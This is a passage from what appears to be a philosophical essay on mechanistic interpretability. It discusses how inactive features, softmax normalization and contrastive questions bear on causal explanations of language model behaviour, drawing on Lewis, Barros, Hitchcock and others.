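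Softmax creates a different difficulty, because the attention a position loses may have gone to many other positions. With 1,000 positions, drawing a negative edge from every score to the weight of every other position would take 999,000 edges. The diagram would need fewer edges if it included the total that softmax divides by. Each score raises this total, and the total lowers every weight, so 1,000 positive edges and 1,000 negative ones are enough, besides the positive edge from each score to its own weight. The total is a reasonable candidate for the missing inhibitor because the network has to compute it. But it combines all the positions, so it does not show which of them drew attention away.

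When an attention head reads from only two positions, its output is a × v₁ + (1 − a) × v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are what it reads from each position and a is the weight on the first. This resembles Geiger and colleagues' simple model, except that a can take any value between 0 and 1. The term 1 − a again has the form of a NOT, although no component suppresses the second position. Nor is that position silent, since softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. The equation describes this competition well, and the idea of a silent part adds little to it.

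### Millions of silent features

If an explanation can cite a feature's inactivity, far too many features qualify. Almost all of the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder are inactive at any given token, and many of them would probably change the model's answer if a researcher activated them strongly enough. The answer therefore depends on their inactivity in the same sense that it depends on the inactivity of the "can't answer" features.

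Lavelle and colleagues call the general version of this the many absences problem. Suppose the milk goes sour because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, but nobody would offer her failure to do so as an explanation. David Lewis thought that all such statements are true but that most are not worth making. He gave the example that people are alive at this moment because there is no nerve gas in the air.

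One could try to exclude the Queen by counting only absences that are abnormal or unexpected. Lavelle and colleagues doubt this would work, because people can ask unusual questions to which normal expectations are irrelevant. This restriction would also work poorly for neural networks, since a feature that is inactive on nearly all text can still matter when someone asks why it was inactive on a particular prompt.

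Barros (2013), in *Negative causation in causal and mechanistic explanation*, calls the tendency of a theory to find too many causes for one effect causal promiscuity. Barros's solution is to treat what needs explaining as a contrast between two or more events or non-events. The contrast then determines which absences are relevant. Suppose a gate has a thousand potential suppressors:

z = ReLU(x − 2y₁ − 2y₂ − … − 2y₁₀₀₀)

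If x is 1 and all the suppressors are silent, z is active, though any one suppressor could have prevented this. The question "Why is z active?" gives no reason to mention one suppressor rather than another. But if someone asks why z is active on this input and silent on a second one, where y₇ is the only active suppressor, the answer is that y₇ is silent on this input.

Real prompts differ in more than one feature. Suppose 100 features are active on each of two prompts and 40 are active on both. Comparing the prompts then reduces the candidates from almost 30 million silent features to the 60 that are active only on the second prompt. Activating these on the first prompt, separately and in groups, would show which of them matter.

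Lewis would say that the other features' silence also helps cause the model's answer, and that researchers leave it out for convenience. Lavelle and colleagues would say that a question without a definite contrast does not yet have an answer, so researchers who leave out those features omit nothing. Their view suits circuit research better, because on Lewis's view a complete explanation of a single token might have to mention millions of features.

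### Whether the researcher's choice makes the explanation less real

A researcher has to choose the contrast, and in the example with a thousand suppressors, each is relevant to some contrast. To include y₇, the researcher would only have to find an input that activates it. This seems to conflict with the demand that explanations refer to real structures. Mebius describes this demand as requiring each element of a mechanistic model to correspond to an element of the mechanism, and mechanisms do not change when someone asks a different question.

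The conflict is smaller than it looks, because choosing a question does not determine its answer. Once the researcher has chosen the second input, activating y₇ in the first run either silences z or it doesn't. Hitchcock makes a similar distinction between a situation's causal structure, which the equations represent, and people's judgements about which event was the cause. Practical interests can influence the judgements without making the structure less objective. The equation for z contains all thousand suppressors whatever the contrast. The contrast determines only which part of the equation an explanation has to mention.

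Ayonrinde and Jaburi's position is compatible with this. They argue that each model has a single ideal explanation, given in terms of its learned structure, and that researchers' explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it. An answer to one contrastive question can be an accurate part of that explanation. They also say that explanations give understanding by compressing what they describe, and a list of 30 million absences would not compress anything.

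Researchers can still choose contrasts badly. Lavelle and colleagues suggest that some alternatives deserve more attention than others. The absence of a meteor strike explains why people in an area are alive if a meteor missed them by only a few degrees, but not if there was no such meteor. By analogy, a researcher could choose an alternative answer that the model gave a substantial probability.

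*The Absent Relata Problem*, a later paper by two of the same authors, recommends combining contrastive explanation with an investigation of the actual processes that produce the effect. For a network, this would mean reporting both the contrast and the active components that suppress the inactive ones. An explanation of why the model answered "Basketball" instead of apologising would then include both the known-answer features and the "can't answer" features they suppressed.

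The choice of variables is a greater threat to realism than the choice of contrast. Hitchcock calls finding an appropriate causal model "more a matter of art than science". If two dictionaries divide the same activations into different features, researchers asking the same question about the same two prompts could name different silent features. Both answers might pass the test of activating the feature, but that test would not show which dictionary, if either, had found the network's real parts.
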